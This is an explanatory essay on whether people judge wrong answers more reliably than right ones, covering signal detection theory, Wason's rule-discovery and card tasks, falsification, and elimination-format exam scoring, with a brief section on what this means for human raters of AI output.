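# Are humans more reliable at eliminating wrong answers than at confirming right ones?

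## What would it mean to be better at eliminating than at confirming?

People who mark exams, sit on juries, review papers or grade AI output spend much of their time judging answers that somebody else has proposed. A confirmation judgement is a judgement that a proposed answer is right, and an elimination judgement is a judgement that it is wrong. Many people believe that elimination is easier. For example, someone with no medical training may be unable to identify a rash, yet feel quite sure that it is not a broken leg.

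Someone who has done a little soldering might face a multiple-choice question about which metal has the highest melting point: tungsten, rhenium, tin or lead. They know that tin and lead melt at low temperatures, so they rule both out, but they have no idea whether to choose tungsten (the right answer) or rhenium. Test designers call this partial knowledge: the solderer can rule out some of the wrong options, known as distractors, but doesn't know enough to pick the right one. Over many questions like this one, the solderer would never be wrong when eliminating options but would pick the right answer only half the time.

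So in one sense the popular belief is obviously true. But "better at eliminating" can mean at least four things:

1. Eliminations are more often correct than confirmations.
2. People are more sensitive when they eliminate, meaning that they tell right from wrong answers better when the task is to find a wrong one.
3. People's confidence in their eliminations matches their actual success more closely.
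4. An elimination carries more information about which answer is right.

Eliminations may be correct more often than confirmations, or people may be more sensitive when eliminating, and either can easily be true without the other. Most of the confusion comes from treating evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Suppose a question has K options and exactly one is right. Someone who picks an option at random is right 1/K of the time, while someone who eliminates one at random is right (K−1)/K of the time. With four options that is 25% against 75%, and with ten it is 10% against 90%. Judged by accuracy alone, a person guessing at random would therefore seem much better at eliminating than at confirming.

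When a question has only two options, eliminating one is the same as choosing the other. A two-option test can therefore show at most that the wording of the instruction affects how people answer, not that they have a separate talent for elimination.

The usual fix is chance-corrected accuracy, (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which is the share of a random guesser's errors that a person avoids. On four-option questions, someone who eliminates a wrong option 80% of the time scores (0.80 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.20. Someone who picks the right option 55% of the time scores (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40, twice as high.

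This is a large improvement on raw percentages, but the formula assumes a particular theory of the mind. Wixted, in *From the Pigeon Lab to the Courtroom*, derives the same correction from high-threshold theory, which holds that a person either remembers something or has no memory of it and guesses. Memory researchers once used the formula widely, but they largely gave it up because experiments contradicted the theory. It predicts that as people become more willing to say "yes", their correct and mistaken yeses should rise together along a straight line. In experiments the line is almost always curved, which suggests that knowledge comes in degrees.

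### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, accounts for those degrees. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives a compact account of the theory, which can be applied to answers as follows. Every candidate answer gives its reader some feeling that it is right. Right answers produce a stronger feeling on average, but the feeling varies, so some wrong answers feel more right than some right ones. On a graph, the strengths of these feelings form two overlapping bell curves, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. When asked whether an answer is right, the person says yes if the feeling exceeds some cut-off, called the criterion. A yes to a right answer is a hit, and a yes to a wrong answer is a false alarm.

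The hit rate and the false-alarm rate each mix two ingredients. Sensitivity, or d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the person cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Response bias is a leaning towards "right" or "wrong" regardless of the evidence, and it depends on where the criterion sits. To get d′, convert each rate into a z score (the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to that proportion of a bell curve) and subtract:

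d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

In Stanislaw and Todorov's illustration, the hit rate is 93.32% and the false-alarm rate is 30.85%. The z scores are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′ is 2.

Suppose a person with d′ = 1 judges answers one at a time. With the criterion halfway between the peaks, this person accepts 69% of right answers and rejects 69% of wrong ones. If the criterion moves up by half a standard deviation, the same person rejects 84% of wrong answers but accepts only 50% of right ones. The person is only applying a stricter standard, but someone who saw just the last two figures might conclude that the person was naturally good at spotting errors.

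The mix of right and wrong answers can make a person seem better at eliminating than at confirming, or the reverse, even when the person has no bias. Suppose the criterion is back in the middle and the person judges 400 answers, of which 100 are right. The person says yes to 69 of the right answers and about 93 of the wrong ones, so only 43% of the yeses are correct. The person says no to about 207 wrong answers and 31 right ones, so 87% of the noes are correct. A "no" from this person is about twice as likely to be correct as a "yes", entirely because most of the answers are wrong. If 300 of the 400 had been right, the two percentages would have been reversed.

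Research on police lineups shows how a field can mistake greater caution for greater ability. In experiments, witnesses who saw photographs one at a time had a higher ratio of correct to false identifications than witnesses who saw them all together (2.93 against 1.86 in the averages Wixted reports). Roughly 30% of American police agencies that use photo lineups adopted the one-at-a-time method. But the ratio also rises when witnesses become more reluctant to choose anybody. For the judge with d′ = 1, the ratio of hits to false alarms rises from 2.2 to 3.2 when the criterion moves up from the middle, with no change in ability. Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues (2015) reviewed this and several related reforms in *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* and concluded that at best they make witnesses more conservative.

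In the simple version of signal detection theory, a person judging single answers has one d′, which measures the separation between the curves for right and wrong answers. Since "yes" and "no" responses share that d′, it makes no sense to call someone more sensitive when rejecting than when accepting. Testing the claim requires two tasks, such as picking the right option and striking out a wrong one, and a calculation of the sensitivity needed to produce the observed performance on each.

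### One ability, two scores

Suppose a person with d′ = 1 sees four options, one right and three wrong. How right each wrong option feels is drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and how right the correct option feels is drawn from a curve of the same width centred on 1. The person chooses the option that feels most right when told to pick the right answer, and the one that feels least right when told to eliminate a wrong answer. Neither task involves a criterion, because the person only compares the options with one another, and nothing about the person changes between the tasks.

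The pick succeeds only if the right option beats all three distractors. The strike fails only if the right option loses to all three. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the formula for the pick among M options:

P(pick is right) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left of x. Putting 1 − Φ(x) in place of Φ(x) gives the chance that the right option comes last, which is the chance that the strike goes wrong. For d′ = 1 the steps are these:

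- One particular distractor feels stronger than the right option with probability 0.2398. (The difference between the two feelings has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, so this is Φ(−1/√2).)
- Two particular distractors both feel stronger with probability 0.1132.
- All three feel stronger with probability 0.0683.

The strike is therefore right with probability 1 − 0.0683 = 0.932. For the pick, the chance that at least one distractor feels stronger is 3 × 0.2398 − 3 × 0.1132 + 0.0683 = 0.448, so the pick is right with probability 0.552. Smith (1982), *Simple algorithms for M-alternative forced-choice calculations*, gives a shortcut for estimating d′ from the pick's accuracy. The natural logarithm of 3 × 0.552 / 0.448 is 1.307, and multiplying it by Smith's constant for four options, 0.767, gives back a d′ of 1.00.

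| Four options, d′ = 1 | Picking the right option | Striking out a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a random guesser | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy of this person | 55% | 93% |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Information about the right answer | 0.30 bits | 0.16 bits |

The chance correction puts the two tasks on an equal footing only if people either know the answer or guess blindly. Someone who knew the answer to 40% of the questions and guessed at the rest would pick the right answer 55% of the time and strike out a wrong one 85% of the time, and both scores would be 0.40 after correction. The person with graded knowledge also picks the right answer 55% of the time but strikes out a wrong one 93% of the time. A researcher who expected 85% might well mistake the extra eight points for a special ability to eliminate wrong answers.

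The better yardstick is the equal-ability benchmark, which is the accuracy that a single level of sensitivity (d′) predicts for picking the right option and for eliminating a wrong one. A researcher estimates d′ from people's picks, calculates how often their eliminations should be right, and compares that with how often they are. If people pick correctly 55% of the time on four-option questions, their eliminations must be right more than 93% of the time to suggest any extra skill at eliminating. With four options and d′ = 2, picks are right 82% of the time and the benchmark for eliminations is 99%, which leaves almost no room to detect an extra skill. With two options and d′ = 1, the predicted accuracy is 76% for both tasks, because eliminating one option is the same as picking the other.

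The benchmark may be slightly too high because it assumes that feelings of rightness vary as much for right answers as for wrong ones. Experiments on vision suggest otherwise. In *Contrast discrimination* (Solomon, 2007), observers saw four striped patches at once, one with higher contrast than the rest, and named a first and a second choice. The equal-variance model overestimates how often second choices are right, particularly for faint patterns, and the results fit a spread that grows slowly with the strength of the signal. If right answers behave like that, people will rank the right option last more often than the equal-variance model predicts. For example, if the spread is a quarter larger for right answers than for wrong ones, which is about what earlier work on faint lights would give here, a person who picks correctly 55% of the time should eliminate correctly about 90% of the time,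 not 93%. We don't know whether exam answers behave like faint patches, but a shortfall of two or three points against the benchmark should not count for much.

Averages over many people cause a larger problem. Merrel, Cirillo and colleagues (2015), in *Multiple-Choice Testing Using Immediate Feedback-Assessment Technique (IF AT®) Forms*, collected 26,175 answers to five-option questions from organic chemistry classes. Students scratched a film off the answer sheet, saw at once whether they were right, and could try again if they were wrong. After 8,775 wrong first answers, students' second answers were correct 44.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing among the remaining four options. Merrel and colleagues interpret this as students learning from their mistakes, but caution that the data only suggest it. Students who already had partial knowledge would produce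 the same pattern without learning anything.

Still, a single d′ that fits the first answers, 66% of which were right, predicts that about 57% of second tries should succeed, twelve points more than the students managed. This gap could arise even if the students weren't bad at ranking the options. Questions and students differ, and wrong first answers are most common where students know least, so second tries come disproportionately from students with little knowledge to use. A benchmark calculated from pooled averages can therefore be off by more than the effect a researcher hopes to find.

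### How much an elimination conveys

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Finding the right option among four equally likely ones takes two bits. Suppose a listener who knows nothing about the subject hears only which option the person with d′ = 1 picked. The listener should give that option a 55.2% chance of being right and each of the others 14.9%. The remaining uncertainty, the sum of −p × log₂ p over the four options, is 1.70 bits, so the pick provided 0.30 bits. If the listener instead hears only which option the person struck out, that option should get 6.8% and each of the others 31.1%. That leaves 1.84 bits of uncertainty, so the strike provided 0.16 bits.

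Reliability cannot make up for this. With four options, eliminating one without ever making a mistake still leaves three and conveys only 2 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits, about as much as picking the right answer 61% of the time. The gap widens with the number of options. With ten, a complementary label (one that names a class that is not correct) conveys 0.15 bits if it is always accurate, while an equally accurate ordinary label (one that names the correct class) conveys 3.3 bits.

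The solderer is a different case. Striking out tin and lead leaves two equally likely options and so conveys a full bit. If the solderer has to pick one option, the pick is right half the time, and a listener who hears only the pick gains 0.21 bits. Elimination conveys more here because the solderer is certain that particular options are wrong and may strike out all of them, as some exam scoring schemes permit. The person with d′ = 1 has no such certainty and may strike out only one option. Whether elimination conveys more for real students or reviewers depends partly on which of these two people they resemble, which is an empirical question.

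### Confidence

That leaves the claim about confidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) call people well calibrated if, over the long run, the proportion of their answers that are right equals the probability they assign to them. People usually do poorly by that standard. In the studies the paper reviews, answers that people gave a 90% chance of being right were right about 75% of the time, and answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time.

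Their own experiments hint that attending to what is wrong with an answer helps. In one, 200 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions and then wrote down a reason before stating their confidence. Writing a reason against the chosen answer brought confidence closer to accuracy, while writing a reason for it made no difference. But the experiment cannot show that confidence in eliminations is more accurate than confidence in confirmations, because every question had only two options. When the question was whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome, 80% confidence in Rome was also 80% confidence against India.

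A comparison on questions with more options has another problem. Researchers have long noticed that people look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, with the changeover at about 75% correct. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) argue in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* that most of this pattern comes from how confidence is measured. People who get everything right can only look underconfident, and people who score at chance on two-option questions, using a confidence scale that starts at 50%, can only look overconfident. Also, because overconfidence is calculated as average confidence minus accuracy, an unlucky run of questions that lowers accuracy raises apparent overconfidence. When Juslin and colleagues controlled for these two effects, the pattern nearly disappeared.

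For the person with d′ = 1, picks are right 55% of the time and strikes are right 93% of the time. Those accuracies fall on opposite sides of the changeover from overconfidence to underconfidence. A similar distortion would probably make the person look overconfident about picks and underconfident about strikes, even if they judged both equally well. To show that people are better calibrated when eliminating, a study would have to compare eliminations and confirmations of about equal difficulty.

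### Raters who know less than the system

This question now has practical importance in AI, where developers depend on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called raters score or compare an AI system's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the system so that its answers earn high predicted ratings. Errors in the ratings can therefore carry over into the system's behaviour.

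The arrangement works well enough while raters can check the answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists work outside the reviewer's expertise as one situation where human supervision does not scale easily. Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot fully judge unaided. One proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Such methods have made progress in limited settings, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using them in production.

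If people are better at eliminating wrong answers, there may be a cheaper way to use raters on tasks beyond their expertise. A rater who could never have written a proof, a diagnosis or a large program might still see that a particular one is wrong, and developers could rely mostly on those judgments. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a similar approach for tasks beyond any single expert, using complementary labels, which identify wrong answers.

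How far the idea can go depends on which of the four claims is true. If raters are more sensitive to wrongness than to rightness, their rejections will stay useful as the answers get harder. But the advantage will shrink as systems improve if rejections have looked reliable only because most candidate answers were wrong. The unbiased judge with d′ = 1 was correct in 87% of its rejections when three answers in four were wrong. If the same judge rated a system that is right nine times out of ten, about 95% of its approvals would be correct, but only 20% of its rejections would be.

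## Why might refuting be easier, and do people try to refute?

A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans proves it, because the next one might be black. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. He argued that scientists can never conclusively verify a universal law, so they should look for observations that would contradict it.

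Many answers are right only if a condition holds in every case. A mathematical proof is right only if every step follows, and a program is right only if it gives the correct output for every permitted input. A reader can reject a proof after finding one bad step, but has to check every step to confirm it.

Finding a flaw settles that a proof is wrong, but a reviewer who finds none may have missed one. Rejections can therefore be more reliable than approvals even when right and wrong proofs are equally common. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 right proofs and 100 wrong ones, finds flaws in 60 of the wrong ones, and never imagines a flaw in a right one. All 60 rejections are correct, but only 100 of the 140 approvals (71%) are.

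For claims that something exists, the asymmetry reverses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that nobody can definitively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because failing to see one in a particular place doesn't rule them out elsewhere. Similarly, one crash confirms "this program has a bug", but a week of trouble-free running doesn't refute it. The same crash also refutes the opposite claim, "this program is correct". Confirming that two of a patient's drugs interact takes one bad pair, while eliminating that answer means checking every pair. The easier task is therefore the one that needs only a single example, which is not always elimination.

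Refutation also depends on background assumptions. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the point to knowledge in general. A failed prediction shows only that at least one thing is wrong, either the hypothesis or an assumption used to make the prediction. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path astronomers calculated from Newton's theory. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its calculated path, and some astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, but this time the error was in Newton's theory, which was replaced by Einstein's.

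Reviewers have the same difficulty on a smaller scale, since a program may fail a test because the test is faulty. If the reviewer of the 200 proofs also wrongly rejects 10 of the 100 right ones, only 60 of the 70 rejections (86%) are correct.

### Short proofs of error and of correctness

Theoretical computer scientists make the asymmetry more exact by asking which claims have short, quickly checkable proofs. Consider the claim that three colours are enough to colour a certain map so that no two neighbouring countries match. A finished colouring proves it, and anyone can check the colouring by looking at each border once. Showing that three colours are not enough may require ruling out an enormous number of colourings, and nobody knows a general way to condense that work into a short proof. Claims that have short proofs when they are true form a class called NP, and those that have short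 disproofs when they are false form a class called co-NP. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ.

Depending on the problem, there may be a short proof for confirming a right answer, for eliminating a wrong one, or for both. Finding one shorter route refutes the claim that a delivery route is the shortest possible, but no general method is known for giving a short proof that a route is the shortest. For prime numbers, both kinds of short proof exist. A pair of factors greater than 1 proves that a number is not prime, and Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short proof that it is prime.

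A short proof of error can be easy to check but very hard to find. In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not, but without finding its factors. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Anyone can check his refutation with one multiplication, but Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding it.

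### Knowing what to avoid

In *Antifragile* (2012), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb argues that people know what is wrong with more certainty than what is right, and so gain most by removing errors and harmful things. He calls this approach via negativa, the negative way. He relies on Popper's asymmetry and on examples such as the health gains from giving up smoking, but does not measure how accurate people's negative judgements are. Some AI researchers make a similar case for training systems on prohibitions.

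Gartmeier, Bauer and colleagues (2008) apply a similar idea to working life in *Negative Knowledge*. They define negative knowledge as experience-based knowledge of what is wrong and what to avoid in a given situation. One of their examples is a New York taxi driver who knows to avoid Broadway, the shortest way to Manhattan Bridge, because of roadworks. Another is a doctor in a Nepalese hospital who greets visiting physicians with a list of seven easy ways to kill a newborn, including feeding it buffalo milk.

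Such knowledge is useful, but the driver still has to know a better route, and Gartmeier and colleagues accept that knowing what not to do isn't enough to act well. Their paper is mainly theoretical, and its evidence is thin. Companies whose employees discuss errors openly tend to perform better, but Gartmeier and colleagues caution that this result doesn't carry over to individuals. They also cite a study of computer users in which experts and novices did not differ significantly in total errors, although novices made far more errors through ignorance of the field.

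However, in their early interviews about various diagnoses, held to prepare for a study of elder-care nursing, some people found the question "What should be avoided?" quite difficult. It became easier once they had thought about what the diagnosis demanded. Perhaps these people worked out what was wrong from what they knew to be right, rather than recalling separate warnings.

### Wason's number triples

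Finding one flaw would be decisive, but that is little help to a reviewer who doesn't look for any. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), the psychologist Peter Wason tested whether people look. 29 psychology students learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter told them whether each set fitted. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

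One 19-year-old student tried 8 10 12, 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All of them fitted, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was wrong too, so she tried 3 10 17 and 0 3 6, and announced that the gaps had to be equal, which is almost the same rule in other words. She then tried 12 8 4, which did not fit. This didn't help her, because falling numbers also break the rule "add the same number each time", which she announced next. Finally she tried 1 4 9, which has unequal gaps. It fitted, and she had the answer after 17 minutes.

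Six of the 29 students gave the right rule at their first announcement. They had tried eight triples on average, compared with fewer than four for the students whose first announcement was wrong. They had also tried about 1.8 triples that conflicted with their own stated ideas for every one that agreed, compared with 0.24 in the other group. Later studies have found similar success rates, and *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) puts the usual share of people who are right first time at about 20%.

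Students didn't always change their minds when told their rule was wrong. After a wrong announcement, their next triple still fitted the rule the experimenter had just rejected slightly more than half the time. Three students reworded their rule and immediately announced it again. Wason compared this to magical thinking, in which people blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording rather than on the spell itself.

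### When looking for a yes can refute

Psychologists took these results as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But the students' choice of triples was less foolish than it looks. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, point out that "seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases that should fail if the hypothesis is right, or testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong. In Wason's task these are the same cases. Any triple that goes up in twos also fits the actual rule, that the numbers go up, so a student who believes in "up in twos" and tries only such triples will never be told that one breaks the rule.

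With a different hidden rule, the same student would soon have discovered the mistake. If the rule had been "three even numbers", the answer to 1 3 5 would have been no, which would have refuted "up in twos" at once. If it had been "consecutive even numbers", only triples that went up in twos could have exposed the mistake.

Klayman and Ha use the term "positive test strategy" for the habit of testing cases that one expects to come out positive, and they show that it is often the better way to find a refutation. Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 have a disease. Using a theory about its causes, a doctor predicts which 100 people have it and is right about 70 of them. If the doctor examines one of those 100 people, there is a 30% chance that the person is healthy, which would refute the theory. If the doctor examines one of the other 900, the chance of refuting it is only 3.3%, because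 30 of them have the disease.

More generally, let p be the share of all cases that have the property. If the hypothesis picks out about the right number of cases, then:

chance that an expected positive refutes ≈ chance that an expected negative refutes × (1 − p) / p

With p = 0.1 the multiplier is 9, as in the example. Testing expected positives is better whenever p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most things people investigate are rare in this sense. Only about one triple in six is in increasing order, so p was low in Wason's task too. The strategy failed there because the students' hypotheses covered far too few triples.

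The choice of test also depends on which mistake matters more. An employer who fears hiring incompetent people should recheck applicants judged competent, and a health official who fears missing infections should re-examine people who tested negative.

### The four cards

Wason's selection task is a purer test of whether people can see where a counterexample might be. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

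The answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, since consonants may have even numbers too. The lecture slides *Wason Selection Task* summarise an experiment from the 1970s in which only 5 of 128 people (3.9%) chose E and 7, while 42 (33%) chose E alone. Turning over the E is a positive test that could refute the rule. People who choose only the E are really trying to test the rule, but they overlook the other card that could refute it.

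People sometimes reason better about familiar rules. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* describes a 1972 version of the selection task in which British subjects checked a postal rule about the stamps needed on sealed and unsealed envelopes. Researchers thought familiarity helped people see the logic, but Griggs and Cox (1982) could not reproduce the benefit when they gave the problem to Americans. It may be that the British subjects remembered what breaking the rule looked like, a form of negative knowledge, so they did not need to work out where a counterexample would be.

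### Telling people to refute

If people merely forget to look for refutations, telling them to should fix the problem, but studies of Wason's 2-4-6 task disagree on whether it does. Ryan Tweney and colleagues reported in 1980 that such instructions changed which triples people tried but didn't help them find the rule. *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* reports that people told to disconfirm solved the problem significantly more often than others. But in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses on a More Difficult Version of Wason's 2–4–6 Task*, where the rule was "three different numbers", the instruction did not significantly improve performance. People did try more triples that conflicted with their hypotheses, but they could not get the evidence they needed. Almost any triple fits such a broad rule, so people rarely get the "no" that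 would show its limits.

It may also matter when people try to refute a hypothesis. Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney (1978) asked people to discover the laws of motion of particles in an artificial universe on a computer screen. According to Cowley and Byrne (2004), in *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, the people who succeeded tended to look for support first and attempt refutation only once they had a well-supported hypothesis. This makes sense because a new hypothesis is usually wrong in some detail, and someone who drops it at the first setback may lose a good idea.

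An experiment by Fenna Poletiek (1996) suggests another reason why the instruction often fails. Poletiek told people to try to get their own hypothesis rejected. *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth* (Cowley and Byrne, 2005) reports that in 54% of tests, people proposed a triple that broke their hypothesis but expected the experimenter to say no, which would have supported the hypothesis. In another 32%, they proposed a triple that fitted it and expected a yes. So in 86% of tests, people still expected their hypothesis to survive. Poletiek's explanation is that a hypothesis is a person's best guess, and it makes little sense to expect one's best guess to fail.

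Giving people a second idea to test works better. In another version of the task, Tweney and colleagues told people that there were two rules, called DAX and MED, and that every triple fitted one or the other. DAX was Wason's rule and MED covered everything else. As Klayman and Ha note, people tried even fewer triples they expected to fail, yet many more people solved the problem. By looking for examples of MED, they found the limits of DAX without having to try to refute their guess about it.

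The second idea has to be helpful. Branchini and colleagues describe experiments by Gale and Ball in which about 75% of people succeeded when 6 4 2 was the example of MED, but only about 20% did when it was 4 4 4. The triple 6 4 2 draws attention to direction, which is what the rule is about. In their own experiment, they asked people to list the properties of 2 4 6 and then test the opposites of those properties, which nearly doubled the success rate. The participants did not test more triples, but they returned to the same hypothesis less often and were more aware that direction mattered. A multiple-choice question supplies rival answers, while someone judging a single proof or essay has to think of them.

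### Other people's ideas

Experts sometimes look for faults in their own plans. Cowley and Byrne asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move, then to rate each line of play they had considered as good, bad or neutral for them. A strong chess program rated the same lines. Five masters found an average of 3.2 lines each that both they and the program judged bad for them, compared with 1.2 for five weaker but experienced players. With ten players, the difference is significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.039).

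Cowley and Byrne take this as evidence that experts are better at refuting their own plans. But the masters were more accurate about every kind of line. On average, 6.6 of their ratings matched the program's, compared with 2.4 for the weaker players, and refutations made up about half of the accurate ratings in both groups. The masters may have been better at judging positions in general, with no special skill at elimination.

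Most people find it easier to refute somebody else's idea than their own. In Cowley and Byrne's 2005 experiments, people tested an imaginary participant Peter's hypothesis that Wason's rule was "even numbers ascending in twos". When they knew the true rule, 90% of their triples were genuine attempts to refute Peter, compared with 22% when they didn't. In a second experiment, the experimenters told half of the 32 participants that the same wrong hypothesis was their own. Of those testing Peter's hypothesis, 62% rejected it, compared with 25% of those testing "their own". Attempts to refute also seemed more common with Peter's hypothesis (32% of triples against 7%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

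Peter's hypothesis was always wrong in the second experiment, so the result could mean that people judge other people's ideas more accurately, or only that they are more inclined to reject them. Trouche and colleagues (2016) provide better evidence in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They had people solve reasoning problems and give their arguments, then showed them one of their own arguments as if someone else had written it. More than half of the people who didn't notice that the argument was their own rejected it. They did so more often when their answer was invalid than when it was valid, so they were not simply being harsher.

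A reviewer might also benefit from not having to come up with the answer. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently used a disconfirming strategy when they only had to assess hypotheses, but not when they also had to generate them.

People also scrutinise conclusions more severely when they dislike them, a tendency known as motivated scepticism. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) asked 75 journal reviewers to referee manuscripts that described the same experimental procedure but reported different results. Reviewers judged the manuscripts much more harshly when the results went against their own theoretical views. Because the procedure was the same, the extra severity was bias, and a reviewer with this bias will reject good work along with bad.

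Finding a flaw is enough to reject an answer, but people often don't look for one, which can undo much of the advantage of refuting. The first reviewer of the 200 proofs searched every proof and caught 60% of the flawed ones. If the same reviewer searched only one proof in four and approved the rest because they seemed plausible, they would catch 15 of the 100 flawed proofs. All 15 rejections would still be correct, but only 54% of the approvals would be, which is barely better than chance.

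## What happens when students strike out wrong answers instead of picking the right one?

An ordinary multiple-choice question doesn't let students show which answers they can rule out. In *Negatively Marked Elimination-Format Multiple-Choice Questions Are Associated with High Cognitive Load*, Newton, Furby and colleagues (2025) asked science students which organ is mainly responsible for producing insulin: the blood, bowel, stomach, pancreas or liver. A student who can rule out the first three but can't choose between the pancreas and the liver has to guess, and to the examiner the answer looks like either full knowledge or none. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* notes that a "don't know" option also hides partial knowledge.

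In the 1950s the psychologist Clyde Coombs and his colleagues proposed giving such students credit for what they did know by having them strike out every option they believe is wrong, a method now called elimination testing. With five options, the usual rule gives one mark for each wrong option struck out and takes away four marks for striking out the right answer. The undecided student strikes out blood, bowel and stomach and scores 3 out of 4. Someone who strikes out options at random scores zero on average.

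Because the marks add up, a student can decide about each option separately. Suppose the student thinks an option has probability p of being right. Striking it out gains one mark with probability 1 − p and loses four with probability p, so the expected gain is:

(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

Striking out an option gains marks on average when its chance of being right is below one in five, which is the chance a student who knows nothing should give each option. If a student thinks the answer is 70% likely to be the pancreas and 30% likely to be the liver, striking out the liver would lose half a mark on average. At 85% and 15%, it would gain a quarter of a mark.

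Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analysed six ways of answering and scoring and showed that misinformed students always have lower expected scores than students who know nothing. Under two of the six, students lose the most when they are confident only that the right answer is wrong. Coombs's rule has the same effect. A student who strikes out only the pancreas, the right answer, scores −4, while one who strikes out everything except the liver scores −1, because three correct strikes offset most of the loss.

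### Other ways to mark the same doubt

In subset selection, which also dates from the 1950s, students do the reverse of elimination and mark every option that might be right. Otoyo and Bush (2018), in *Addressing the Shortcomings of Traditional Multiple-Choice Tests*, give the conventional scoring rule. With five options, students gain four marks for including the right answer and lose one for each distractor they include. Marking the pancreas and the liver therefore scores 3, the same as striking out the other three options. The two rules always give the same score if the student keeps the same options, but people may not keep the same ones under both instructions.

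Ordinary negative marking lets students pick one option or leave the question blank, and a wrong pick costs a quarter of the marks for a right one. Arnold and Arnold designed a rule for elimination that matches it. Striking out the right answer always costs that same quarter, and a student who keeps the right answer while striking out x distractors from n options earns this share of full marks:

x / ((n − x)(n − 1))

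A student who rules out three of five options but can't decide between the pancreas and the liver gets 3/8 of a mark. Guessing between the two under negative marking would earn the same on average. Otoyo and Bush tested a scheme with no deductions, in which students get one mark divided by the number of options they keep if the right answer is among them, and nothing otherwise.

| Rule (five options, 4 marks available) | Keeps only the right answer | Keeps it and one other | Keeps it and two others | Rules out the right answer |
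|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary marking, student guesses | 4 | 2 on average | 1.33 on average | 0 |
| Negative marking, student guesses | 4 | 1.5 on average | 0.67 on average | −1 |
| Coombs's rule, or conventional subset selection | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 to −4 |
| Arnold and Arnold's rule | 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | −1 |
| Marks divided among the options kept | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

(The averages in the guessing rows are for students who guess among the options they have not ruled out.)

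The scoring rule also affects how much doubt a student should admit. The student in the earlier example thinks the pancreas is 70% likely and the liver 30%. Under Coombs's rule, the student gets 3 points for keeping both answers but an average of 2.5 for striking out the liver, so the student should keep both. Under Arnold and Arnold's rule, the student gets only 1.5 points for keeping both, so the student should strike out the liver.

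This holds for any number of options. Let P be the student's probability that the right answer is among the k options kept. With five options, the expected share of full marks under Arnold and Arnold's rule is 5P/(4k) − 1/4. P/k is the average probability of the options kept, so it is highest when the student keeps only the favourite. Dividing the marks equally has the same effect. Under either scheme, students who care only about their average mark have a reason to keep more than one option only when two or more seem exactly equally likely.

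Real students also care about avoiding losses. De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams*, simulated students who weigh losses more heavily than gains. The more risk-averse these students were, the more doubt they expressed and the lower their expected scores were. An elimination score therefore reflects a student's caution as well as their knowledge.

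### Higher marks from the same knowledge

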